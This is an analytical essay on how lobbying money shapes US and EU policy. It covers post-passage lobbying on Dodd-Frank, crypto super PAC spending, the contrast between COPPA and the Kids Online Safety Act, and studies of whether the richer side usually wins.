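Most research assumes that lobbying ends when Congress votes. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) tested this assumption, in work published as a journal article in 2017. The study found 76,641 cases in which a lobbying report named one of 174 contested House bills that became law between 2001 and 2010. It then compared the quarter of the lobbying with the date of the final vote in Congress.

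Of the cases with clear timing, 44% came after that vote. Lobbying in the same quarter as the vote could have come before or after it, and counting all of it as earlier lowers the share to 37%. Both percentages give most weight to the few laws that attract many lobbyists. If every law counts equally, the average share is 23%.

The share of reports that come after a law passes depends on how much the law leaves for agencies to decide and on who gains from the details. All 25 reports on a 2006 law about nuclear cooperation with India came before the vote, while 171 of the 205 reports on a tax law from the same Congress came afterwards. Bills from the committees that handle energy, commerce and taxes had some of the highest shares, and homeland security bills had some of the lowest.

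You's explanation builds on the free-rider problem, which discourages companies from paying to lobby before a vote. Afterwards, a company can ask an agency for an exemption that covers only its own products, and nobody else will do that on its behalf. Small and medium-sized companies spent 47% of their Dodd-Frank lobbying money after the law passed, compared with 36% for larger ones. Defenders of a new law may therefore face opponents who didn't lobby before the vote.

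Some of this lobbying might have been about the next bill, especially for spending laws that Congress renews every year. But a comparison of those laws with longer-lasting ones found similar timing in both. A more serious limit for an advocate is that lobbying after the vote is not always an attack on the law. Two companies may both accept a rule and fight each other over its wording.

By 2012, 871 groups had reported lobbying on Dodd-Frank itself. You's figures for companies and trade associations imply that they spent about $279 million lobbying on it, including $108 million (39%) in the roughly two and a half years after it passed.

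The law required 398 rules, so banks still had plenty to lobby about after it passed. Commercial banks raised their lobbying spending from $56.6 million in 2010 to $61.5 million in 2011, according to The Daily Beast. Tobacco lobbying, by contrast, fell by almost two-thirds in the year after the companies settled with the states. Truthout reports that more than 70% of the 225 rules due by early 2012 were late. Delay helps a regulated company because it can carry on as before until the rule takes effect.

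These sums leave out much of the work. Lawyers who argue with agencies over draft rules often do not have to register as lobbyists, and *Lawyers as Lobbyists* estimates that total spending on them is several times reported lobbying spending. The stakes are high enough to justify this spending. In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, Libgober (2020) tracked share prices in the hours after the Federal Reserve announced its Dodd-Frank rules. Meetings with the Fed and written comments were associated with unexpected gains worth tens of billions of dollars. Lobbying may not have caused all of those gains, since companies with good prospects may also be the ones that ask for meetings.

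Advocates find this stage hard because agencies want long technical submissions and few reporters follow the process. When international bank regulators asked for comments on how much capital banks should hold, they received 273 letters, 27 of them from consumers. But Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, concluded that small advocacy groups did much better against the financial industry than existing theories would predict, partly by keeping public attention on reform. So advocates need not match their opponents' spending dollar for dollar to protect a law after it passes.

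### The rule that banks removed before it took full effect

Section 716 of Dodd-Frank shows how a policy win can later be lost. It required banks with federally insured deposits to move some of their riskier swaps into separate companies, so that taxpayers would not have to cover the losses. Swaps are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil.

| Date | What happened |
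|---|---|
| April 2010 | Senator Blanche Lincoln proposes the rule |
| July 2010 | A narrower version becomes law, with three years before it takes effect |
| Mid-2013 | Regulators give large banks up to two more years |
| October 2013 | The House votes 292–122 to repeal most of it, but the Senate does not act |
| December 2014 | Congress repeals most of it in a $1.1 trillion spending law |

The New York Times reported in 2013 that more than 70 of the 85 lines in the House bill reflected recommendations from Citigroup. The Senate would probably not have passed that bill on its own, so supporters of repeal added its text to a bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. Legislators who wanted to save section 716 would have had to risk a shutdown. This reversed the status quo advantage, which should have protected the rule by then.

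Dodd-Frank lost one rule, but most of the law has survived. The consumer bureau won a Supreme Court case over its funding in 2024, then lost nearly half of its maximum budget in July 2025, when Congress changed the formula. Gillison (2024), in *US bank lobbyists ranks swell to post-crisis high amid regulatory pushback*, found that large banks and their trade groups had 486 lobbyists at the end of 2023, the most since the financial crisis. Midsize banks did much of the hiring because they faced new rules after that year's bank failures. The threat of new rules seems to drive lobbying after a law passes as well as before, by bringing lobbyists back to the old law.

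### Cryptocurrency's arrival in Washington

Cryptocurrency companies, which issue or trade digital tokens, resemble AI companies more closely than banks do. They grew rich in about ten years and had little presence in Washington at first, whereas banks were rich long before 2008.

Public Citizen counted $2.2 million of crypto lobbying in 2018 and $9 million in 2021. By later counts, it exceeded $20 million in both 2022 and 2023, although those were bad years for the industry. Revenue at Coinbase, the largest American exchange, fell from $7.8 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2022, and the rival exchange FTX collapsed that November. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Coinbase, alleging that it ran an unregistered exchange. Companies could still pay lobbyists with money saved during the boom, so wealth may have made the increase possible, but the threat from regulators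 better explains its timing.

The cryptocurrency industry's largest political investment was Fairshake, a super PAC with two affiliates, one for each party. Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of its money. The network raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections and spent over $130 million. According to *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026), that made Fairshake the largest industry PAC by independent spending, and AI companies on both sides of the regulation debate have since copied it.

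Fairshake spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a critic of large banks and an ally of Warren, in the California Senate primary, and Porter finished third. It spent about $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. It also spent about $10 million supporting each of two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and both won. Its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency.

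The industry soon got much of what it wanted. In February 2025, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. In July, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The law requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of tokens, and in return gives them a clear legal status. The House also passed the Clarity Act, a broader bill that would decide which agency regulates which tokens.

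### Whether Fairshake bought the law

The vote counts do not support the simplest claim about Fairshake, that it changed the votes by changing who sat in Congress. The Senate passed the GENIUS Act by 68 votes to 30. If Moreno, Slotkin and Gallego had all voted against it, it would still have had 65 votes, more than enough to pass. The House had already passed an earlier version of the Clarity Act in May 2024, six months before the general election, with 71 Democrats in favor.

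Fear is a better explanation. A senator who saw $40 million go into Ohio might vote for a crypto bill to avoid becoming the next target. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act, which needed some of their votes to reach 60. Porter lost two months before the 2024 House vote, so fear could have affected that vote too. But Porter might have lost anyway, and Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Donald Trump won by 11.

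The change of administration explains much more. In 2024, President Biden vetoed a resolution that would have relaxed the accounting rules for companies holding crypto. Trump promised to fire the SEC's chairman, his family started a crypto business, and his appointees dropped the Coinbase case without a vote in Congress. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, so its spending cannot explain Trump's victory, though some of its donors gave to him separately.

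Public indifference probably helped too. Few voters chose a candidate because of stablecoin rules, so a legislator could please the industry with little risk of losing votes. With the president also in favor, a stablecoin law was likely in 2025 whatever Fairshake did.

The next two years tested these explanations. Fairshake had raised $193 million for the 2026 elections by early that year. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the total raised by all crypto PACs at about $260 million. Yet in September 2026 the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, weeks before an election in which the PACs could punish its opponents. This suggests that fear of Fairshake was not enough to pass a bill, though the Clarity Act was a harder case than the GENIUS Act, partly because banks objected to letting crypto companies pay customers rewards that resemble interest.

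The PACs did poorly in November. A Fairshake spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favorite and in only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

| | Ohio, 2024 | Ohio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto spending to defeat Brown | About $40 million | $64 million |
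| National conditions | Trump wins the state by 11 points | Democrats win across the country |
| Result | Brown loses | Brown wins |

The industry spent 60% more against Brown in 2026 and got the opposite result, although he also faced a different Republican, which makes the two races harder to compare. It also lost Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Some spending may have helped. The network put more than $13 million into Nebraska, where its ally Pete Ricketts survived a strong challenge, and crypto PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries, $30.8 million of it backing winners.

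Fairshake probably made some Democrats more willing to vote for crypto bills, which may have helped the GENIUS Act pass sooner or made it friendlier to the industry. The evidence does not show that Fairshake's spending caused the law to pass. The 2024 election did far more than Fairshake's budget to make crypto legislation harder for opponents to stop. The industry also has to keep spending to protect its gains, since a new president could replace the SEC's leaders and bring back the policies it spent so much to remove.

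### Adding upkeep to the price of a win

Before the vote on a law, a funder should count only part of the cost of defending it, because that cost arises only if the law passes.

Suppose a $10 million campaign would raise a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 25%, a price of $2 million per percentage point. If the bill passes, defending the law would cost $1 million a year for ten years. The campaign makes that $10 million expense five percentage points more likely, which adds $0.5 million to the expected cost and raises the price to only $2.1 million per point.

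The risk of losing the law later matters more. Suppose the law has an 80% chance of lasting ten years if someone defends it and a 50% chance if nobody does. With a defense, the campaign's five points are worth four points of a lasting law, at $2.63 million each. Without one, they are worth two and a half, at $4 million each. If a richer industry doubled the cost of the defense to $20 million, each point would still cost only $2.75 million.

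Once the law has passed, spending $10 million on defending it raises its chance of survival by 30 percentage points, at about $0.33 million per point. This is a sixth of what the funder paid for each point added to its chance of passing. These survival rates are invented, and a real funder would have to estimate them from the law's wording, its remaining deadlines and the must-pass bills to which opponents could attach a repeal. But if the real numbers are similar, a funder who spends the whole budget on passing a law gives up the cheapest influence available.

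## Comparing early and late laws for the internet industry

Internet companies provide better evidence than banks or cryptocurrency companies of how the cost of influencing policy changes as a small industry becomes a large one. Banks were rich long before Dodd-Frank, and cryptocurrency companies have lobbied for only a few years. Congress passed two of its first important laws on internet companies' business in 1996 and 1998, before Facebook existed. Facebook's owner, Meta, is now among the country's largest corporate spenders on lobbying. If wealth makes influence more expensive, laws that restrict these companies should have been much easier to pass in the 1990s than they are today.

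### What made the platforms start lobbying

Microsoft gave Washington little attention as it grew very large. It hired its first staff lobbyist there in 1995, when it already dominated the market for PC software. In May 1998 the Justice Department and 20 states sued it for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, and in June 2000 a judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court overturned that order a year later. Microsoft's lobbying spending rose from roughly $4 million in 1998 to roughly $6 million in 2000. ProMarket traces the technology industry's political activity to the antitrust pressure on Microsoft.

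Google began lobbying sooner. Tech Transparency Project's *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* reports that Google hired its first Washington lobbyists in 2003, five years after its founding. In 2011 the FTC began investigating whether Google was an illegal monopoly. Within days of the news, Google hired 12 more lobbying firms, and its lobbying spending rose by more than two-thirds the next year. The FTC eventually closed the case without acting against the company.

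The table shows federal lobbying by the four largest platforms. The 2010 column and Microsoft's figures for 2018 and 2020 are approximate.

| | 2010 | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $5 million | $21.2 million | $7.5 million | $13.1 million | $6.5 million (two quarters) |
| Meta | $0.4 million | $12.6 million | $19.7 million | $26.3 million | $19.0 million (three quarters) |
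| Amazon | $2 million | $14.4 million | $18.7 million | $17.8 million | $4.4 million (one quarter) |
| Microsoft | $7 million | $10 million | $9 million | $10.1 million | $5 million (two quarters) |

The 2025 figures for Google and Amazon come from Everything-PR's *Corporate Lobbying Expenses* (2026). Those for Meta and Microsoft come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One's 2025 figure for Google's parent company, Alphabet, is $16.6 million because it includes other subsidiaries. The 2026 figures combine reports by Axios and Digi.no with Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), which found that Meta's $5.9 million in the third quarter was the most of any large technology company.

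Google's reported lobbying spending fell after 2018 partly because of an accounting change. In early 2020 it moved its lobbyists into a subsidiary and stopped reporting the cost of lobbying by executives who worked for the parent company. Tech Transparency Project calculates that one week of lobbying by the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have added at least $4.3 million to the 2022 total, because the disclosure rules count a share of his $226 million pay. Google also dropped 12 outside lobbying firms in 2019, but they had cost it only $1.8 million the year before. Google attributes the decline to several factors, including the pandemic and a reorganization of its government affairs operation, and calls the subsidiary a technical change that complies with disclosure laws.

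After a privacy scandal, Facebook's spending rose by 56% between 2018 and 2020, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech, Big Cash*. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that by then both the FTC and the Justice Department had announced broad reviews of the large platforms. The government sued Facebook for monopolization at the end of 2020.

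Amazon had another motive for lobbying. Fortune (2018) reported that the company set a lobbying record in the third quarter of 2018 while competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

These events make threat look like the main cause, but size probably mattered too. According to ProMarket, the platforms began making political contributions one after another as each reached a certain scale. Public Citizen's *New Economy Titans, Old School Tactics* reports that Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook together spent $7.5 million on lobbying in 2009 and $55.4 million in 2018. Their combined revenue grew slightly faster, from roughly $90 billion to $690 billion, so the elasticity of lobbying spending with respect to revenue was about 1.

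After 2018, lobbying spending no longer kept pace with revenue. Meta's and Amazon's combined revenue more than tripled by 2025, while their lobbying spending rose by about 63%, an elasticity of about 0.4. Including Google would lower the elasticity to about 0.15, though some of that drop would come from the accounting change. Microsoft, which has had an established lobbying office the longest, has increased its revenue about 12-fold since 2000, yet after inflation it spends less on lobbying than it did then.

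So lobbying spending seems to grow about as fast as revenue while a company builds its Washington operation, and much more slowly afterwards. Spending has also been nearly flat, after inflation, across the ten American companies with the highest revenue, which include Amazon and Alphabet. Everything-PR found that their combined lobbying spending rose by 36% between 2016 and 2025, or 1.6% after inflation.

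Recent lawsuits over children's safety fit the threat explanation less well. In late March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against Meta in cases about harm to children. Meta then spent $11.9 million on lobbying over the next two quarters, only about 2% more than in the same quarters of 2025. This comparison uses the nine-month total for 2025 from Minkin (2025) and the first-quarter figures from Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026). Meta may already have had all the lobbyists it could use. It may also have put its extra money into elections, since technology companies and their leaders had given more than $190 million to super PACs by April, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

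### Children online in 1998 and since 2022

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Center for Media Education, a small nonprofit in Washington, started the campaign for such a law in 1996 with a report on sites that used games and prizes to get personal details from children. In June 1998 the FTC told Congress that 89% of the children's sites it had surveyed collected such information and that fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada introduced a bill in July, and Congress passed it in October as part of a large spending bill.

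No record shows what either side spent on COPPA, but the companies had little reason to fight it because few of them made money from children's data. Many online businesses accepted the bill once its sponsors had narrowed it. Bryan's first version required sites to notify the parents of teenagers up to 16, but he dropped that part after civil liberties groups and companies objected.

The advocates gained a lasting law for very little money. Companies also benefited, because they could treat 13-year-olds like adults, and a general-audience site had duties only if it actually knew that a user was under 13. Many services told younger children to stay away but did not check ages. The concession that made COPPA easy to pass in 1998 has been hard to reverse, and senators have been trying to extend the protection to teenagers since at least 2021.

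The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2022, a few months after the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, together with an extension of COPPA. House leaders never brought it to a vote, and the sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025.

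| | COPPA | KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | July 1998 | February 2022 |
| Time before Congress | 3 months | 4 years and 5 months by July 2026 |
| Result | Law since October 1998 | Passed the Senate once; senators still negotiating in July 2026 |
| Main duty | Get parents' consent before collecting data | Take reasonable care to prevent harm |
| Industry's position | Mostly accepted the narrowed bill | Divided |

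Meta spent about $70 million on federal lobbying between January 2024 and September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025) confirms that Meta lobbied on children's privacy bills in 2024, but the company also lobbied on AI, chip exports, energy and much else. If a fifth of the money went to children's safety, that would be $14 million. Google lobbied on at least a dozen AI and children's safety bills in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

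The supporters' spending is even harder to estimate. Charities and parents whose children had died led the campaign, and much of their effort doesn't appear in lobbying reports. Microsoft, Snap and X also endorsed KOSA, though Snap and X each spent about $1 million or less on all lobbying in 2025.

By 2026 Meta had tried to add a clause to KOSA giving the industry legal immunity from claims over children's safety and privacy, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). This is an opponent's account, since Issue One wants stricter rules for social media, but Meta had a clear motive because the clause could have ended thousands of lawsuits. Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026) reports that Meta has since set aside money for a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico. The penalty is about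 950 times what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. KOSA's supporters now have to watch for amendments that would leave children with less legal protection than they have without the bill.

### Section 230 and the attempts to change it

Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If someone defames a neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can sue the author but generally not the network. The law also lets sites remove posts they find objectionable without becoming liable for the ones they leave up.

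The law was a response to a May 1995 ruling by a New York judge, who held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. The ruling meant that services could reduce their legal risk by not moderating at all. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden introduced a bill the next month to remove that incentive. The House approved it 420 to 4 in August, and it became law in February 1996 as part of the Telecommunications Act.

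Telephone and cable companies lobbied heavily on the Telecommunications Act, but they were fighting over who could enter whose market. Online services such as America Online and Prodigy supported Section 230 without having to spend much on it. Few legislators or lobbyists foresaw how much money would depend on it.

Early action here helped the industry. Companies that did not yet exist received a legal protection worth billions of dollars, and the status quo advantage has kept it in place ever since. Anyone who wanted websites to bear more responsibility could have asked for a narrower law in 1995 at very little cost. So if advocates wait for an industry to grow, others may write the rules first.

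Congress has narrowed Section 230 in one important way. A 2018 law known as FOSTA removed its protection for sites that knowingly help sex traffickers. Technology companies first opposed the change, but Facebook and the industry's main trade group came to support an amended version, and the Senate passed it 97 to 2. The bill was signed about a year after it was introduced. Google spent more on lobbying in 2018 than in any other year, so high industry spending did not prevent the law.

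Broader changes have failed. Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for an end to Section 230, and members of Congress introduced dozens of bills to amend or repeal it between 2020 and 2025, but none became law. Many Republicans think platforms remove too many posts and want to make them liable for removals, while many Democrats think platforms leave up too much harmful material. A bill that satisfies one party therefore usually loses the other's support, and this would be true even if the platforms didn't lobby.

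### The defeat of SOPA and PIPA

Two copyright bills show how an organized public can defeat well-funded supporters of a law. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let courts order American search engines to stop linking to foreign websites that offered pirated films and music, and order American payment companies to stop serving those sites.

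Film studios, record labels and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills. The Chamber spent about $66 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2011, almost seven times as much as Google. On January 18, 2012, the English Wikipedia blocked access to its articles for a day, and Google covered its logo with a black bar and linked to a petition that collected millions of signatures. When the protest began, the news organization ProPublica counted 80 members of Congress who publicly supported the bills and 31 who opposed them. A day later, it counted 65 supporters and 101 opponents. Leaders in both chambers shelved the bills that week.

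The internet companies sided with the protesters. At little cost to themselves, they gave the campaign the front pages of some of the most visited sites in the world, which no advocate could have afforded to buy. A group trying to pass KOSA cannot ask Facebook to do the same. The protesters also only had to stop a bill, which is easier than passing one. The episode therefore shows that a large lobbying budget can fail when voters suddenly pay attention, but not that public anger can get a law through both chambers.

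### Digital lobbying in the European Union

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the digital industry's entries in the EU's transparency register. They found that it spent €97 million a year on lobbying in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of 56% in four years. Meta spent the most in 2025, about €10 million.

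Spending rose partly because the number of lobbying organizations grew from 612 in 2021 to 733 in 2025. Spending per organization rose by about 30%, only slightly faster than prices. The campaign groups have an interest in showing that the industry is powerful, and the register's broad spending ranges make any total imprecise, but the upward trend is probably real. Google, Apple and Amazon also each met EU officials more often than any single European company did, according to a *Financial Times* analysis summarized in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026).

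The EU nevertheless passed its two strictest laws on large platforms during this period. The European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and both became law in the autumn of 2022, which is quick for EU legislation of that size. The Digital Markets Act limits how dominant platforms can favor their own products, and the Digital Services Act requires them to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors. The companies were already much richer by then than when Congress passed COPPA.

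European and American legislators faced the same companies, so the companies' wealth cannot explain why the EU passed broad laws and the US did not. The EU has no filibuster, its courts protect speech less than American courts do, and few of the companies that would bear the costs are European. The EU's laws may be harder to defend than they were to pass. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the EU's privacy and AI rules.

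### How much of the difference wealth explains

The most useful comparison for COPPA is the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which Congress passed in the same spending law in October 1998. COPA made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see sexual material that the law defined as harmful to them. It was just as early and as easy to pass as COPPA, but civil liberties groups sued, and a judge blocked it before anyone could enforce it. After ten years in court, the case ended in 2009 with the law still blocked because it restricted adults' freedom of speech.

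KOSA raises some of the same problems as COPA. Its critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that platforms would avoid liability by hiding lawful posts about subjects such as sexuality or mental health. Courts have blocked several state laws on children's use of the internet, often in cases brought by the trade group NetChoice. NetChoice reported spending only $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. Its lawyers have probably done more to stop such rules than one would expect from that budget, but they rely on a constitutional argument that money alone could not provide.

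The policy questions have also become harder. A regulator can check whether a site asked for a parent's consent, but deciding whether a platform took reasonable care to prevent anxiety or eating disorders means judging its design and weighing disputed research. Partisan deadlock is a good explanation for the failure to change Section 230 but a poor one for the failure of KOSA, which won 91 votes in the Senate. House leaders' objections about free speech and the companies' lobbying are both plausible explanations for KOSA's failure, and nobody outside the negotiations can say which mattered more.

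Some early proposals failed too. In May 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a general online privacy law covering adults as well as children. Congress did not pass one, even though Google had no lobbyists and Facebook was almost four years from its launch. A comparison of COPPA with KOSA covers an early success and a late struggle, so it is easy to overlook early failures like this one.

Some late bills have passed quickly. Congress took seven weeks to pass a 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a ban. ByteDance spent a record $10.4 million on lobbying that year. President Trump then delayed the deadline repeatedly and arranged a sale to investors, so ByteDance did better after the vote than before it. The Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, became law in May 2025 after 11 months, with the large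 platforms' support.

Wealth could still matter in ways that lobbying reports don't show. Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a July 2026 Senate hearing on children's safety. A small company's chief executive would probably not have received that help. Such access may have reduced KOSA's momentum, but the effect can't be quantified.

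For a rough sense of scale, suppose a bill like COPPA had a 90% chance of passing in 1998 and a bill like KOSA has a 30% chance in a given Congress today. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying lowered the climate bill's chance by 13 percentage points. If lobbying lowers KOSA's chance by as much, it explains a little over a fifth of the 60-point gap. If it lowers KOSA's chance by twice as much, it explains a little over two-fifths. Wealth accounts for only part of that lobbying, since the companies' stakes and the threats against them have grown too.

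On these assumptions, wealth probably explains less than a fifth of the difference between COPPA and KOSA. The share is likely to be even smaller for Section 230, because the parties disagree about what should replace the law. Both estimates rest on invented starting chances and a result from climate policy, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They would have to be wrong by much more than that for wealth to be the main reason internet laws have become harder to pass.

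## Estimating what money buys when the public is watching

In the comparison of COPPA with KOSA, the figure for the effect of lobbying came from a single climate bill. Famous fights are a poor guide to what money usually achieves, because people remember them for being unusual. A better test is to pick ordinary issues at random and see whether the richer side tends to win.

### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

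Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues ran this test on the US federal government in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue he or she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers who treat nursing home residents. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for four years.

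They treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not those people worked together, and found 214 sides. They measured each side's resources with an index of ten figures, including its members' lobbying spending, campaign contributions and finances, and the number of its lobbyists who had recently held government jobs.

Policy stayed the same on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. The book's finding that about 60% of lobbying campaigns failed is based on the four-year figure, though groups that wanted to keep the existing policy succeeded when nothing changed. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, suggests that the success rate might have been higher over a longer period, since policy changed on ten more issues between the second and fourth years.

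Money was a poor predictor of which side would win. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did 47% of the time. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes two of the cases. In one, telephone companies wanted Congress to repeal a 3% phone-bill tax dating from the Spanish-American War. They had plenty of money, a former White House counsel as their lobbyist, nearly 100 groups on their side and no organized opponents. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with only two votes against it, but Senate leaders had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared. In the other case, banks repeatedly failed to stop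 credit unions from taking on more customers, because the credit unions had a small-town image that voters liked and a federal regulator on their side.

### How a small percentage can hide a large effect

The "less than 5%" figure measures how well money predicts the winner, not how much it changes the odds. After accounting for other factors, such as the administration's position, Baumgartner and colleagues found that money did help. They compared sides with fewer resources than their opponents (at the 20th percentile) to sides with more (at the 80th). For sides seeking change, the chance of getting at least some of it within two years rose from 17% to 32%. For sides defending existing policy, the chance of success rose from 76% to 94%.

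Suppose half of all campaigns for change had a 17% chance of success and the other half, with more money, had a 32% chance. Money would explain only about 3% of the variation in who won, because other factors and luck would still decide most results. But the richer half would win almost twice as often, and a funder would care a great deal about that difference of 15 percentage points.

Two other results make money look less important. Its effect faded over time, and after four years the researchers could no longer detect it for sides seeking change. The president also mattered more than money. The chance of change within two years was 24% if the administration did not defend the existing policy and 6% if it did.

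However, the study probably understates the effect of money. Its lobbying figures cover everything an organization spent, so a large company counted as a rich opponent even on an issue it barely worked on. Errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

Groups also spend more when they expect a hard fight. Well-funded sides tended to face well-funded opponents, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Kang corrected for the same pattern in her energy data because it can hide the effect of opponents' money.

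The 19 lopsided issues are too few to settle the question, but their outcomes are consistent with the status quo advantage. Defenders of existing policy won on six of the seven issues where they had far more resources. Advocates of change won on five of the 12 where they did, about the rate at which policy changed across all the issues.

### Past victories and the largest lobbies

Baumgartner and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result, which is that existing policy already reflects what money bought in the past. Their example is student loans. Banks lent to students, the government guaranteed repayment, and the banks earned fees at almost no risk. To keep this arrangement, the banks only needed Congress to leave the law alone, which it usually does. A study of proposed changes would miss most of what the banks had already gained. Congress ended the arrangement in 2010, when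 the banks were still rich.

AI companies have less of this kind of advantage. They did not have to pay for the lack of federal safety rules, because Congress had never written any. But they still benefit from it, since advocates of new rules have to overcome the status quo however it came about.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* offers another explanation for the weak results: adding up everyone's money hides a small elite that usually wins. The 100 businesses and business associations that lobbied most accounted for between 37% and 48% of all business lobbying spending from 1998 to 2012. The group's membership also became more stable, with about 91% keeping their places from 2011 to 2012, compared with 76% from 1998 to 1999.

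The cost of joining roughly doubled between 1998 and 2009, to $4.93 million a year in 2012 prices. That is about $7 million in today's prices, close to what Anthropic will spend in 2026 if it continues at its first-half pace.

The argument relies on research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that the positions of major interest groups predicted policy much better than public opinion did. The 98 issues allow a partial check. Baumgartner and colleagues counted how many of the organizations on each side appeared on *Fortune*'s list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organizations in Washington. Sides with more of these organizations were no more successful, partly because organizations on the list opposed each other on 17 issues. The check is imperfect because the list was based on reputation and included labor unions. Still, it suggests that the top AI companies would be most dangerous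 to an advocate when they agree.

Researchers have since returned to the same issues. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, examined how business's success depends on its opponents. The original data had suggested such a link, since business beat labor unions on nine of 11 issues but won only nine of 16 against coalitions that included citizen groups. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, ask whether the original winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups, but their abstract does not give the answers.

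### Why attention might matter

An average over 98 issues combines a few that attract heavy lobbying with many that attract very little. In a random sample of 137 issues, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) found in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* that the typical issue involved 15 interest groups, while eight issues involved more than 300. The busiest 5% of issues drew over 45% of the lobbying, and the quietest half drew less than 3%.

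*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) explains why companies do well on issues that get little public attention, such as the rules for corporate takeovers. Culpepper attributes their influence more to their capacity to lobby and to legislators' deference than to campaign donations. A legislator who knows little about a technical subject, and whose voters are not following it, loses nothing by accepting a company's advice. Once newspapers cover the issue, the legislator has to worry about how voters will react.

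Culpepper later added, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), that an issue's prominence hurts companies most when they disagree with one another or when their position is unpopular. Swiss business groups lost public votes on immigration and executive pay. But they were united against an inheritance tax, presented it as a threat to small and medium-sized businesses, and helped turn voters against it. He also notes that the largest technology companies increasingly lobby on their own instead of through associations, which makes it easier for governments to play them against each other.

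Attention does not seem to prevent policy change. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, policy changed within four years on 19 of the 34 issues that got a lot of attention (56%) and on 21 of the other 64 (33%). The difference may be because reporters and officials focus on issues where they already expect a change.

### Small and large groups in the European Union

In 2020 Stevens and De Bruycker tested whether money matters less on prominent issues. They surveyed 183 lobbyists who had worked on 41 EU policy issues and estimated each group's chance of being influential from its number of staff and the issue's news coverage.

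| | One staff member | 50 staff members |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet issue | 3% | 70% |
| Prominent issue | 25% | 7% |

The large group was more than 20 times as likely to be influential on quiet issues, but the small group did better on prominent ones. For example, a savings banks' association with more than 30 staff in Brussels had no influence on a proposed tax on financial transactions, while a network of development charities with five staff did.

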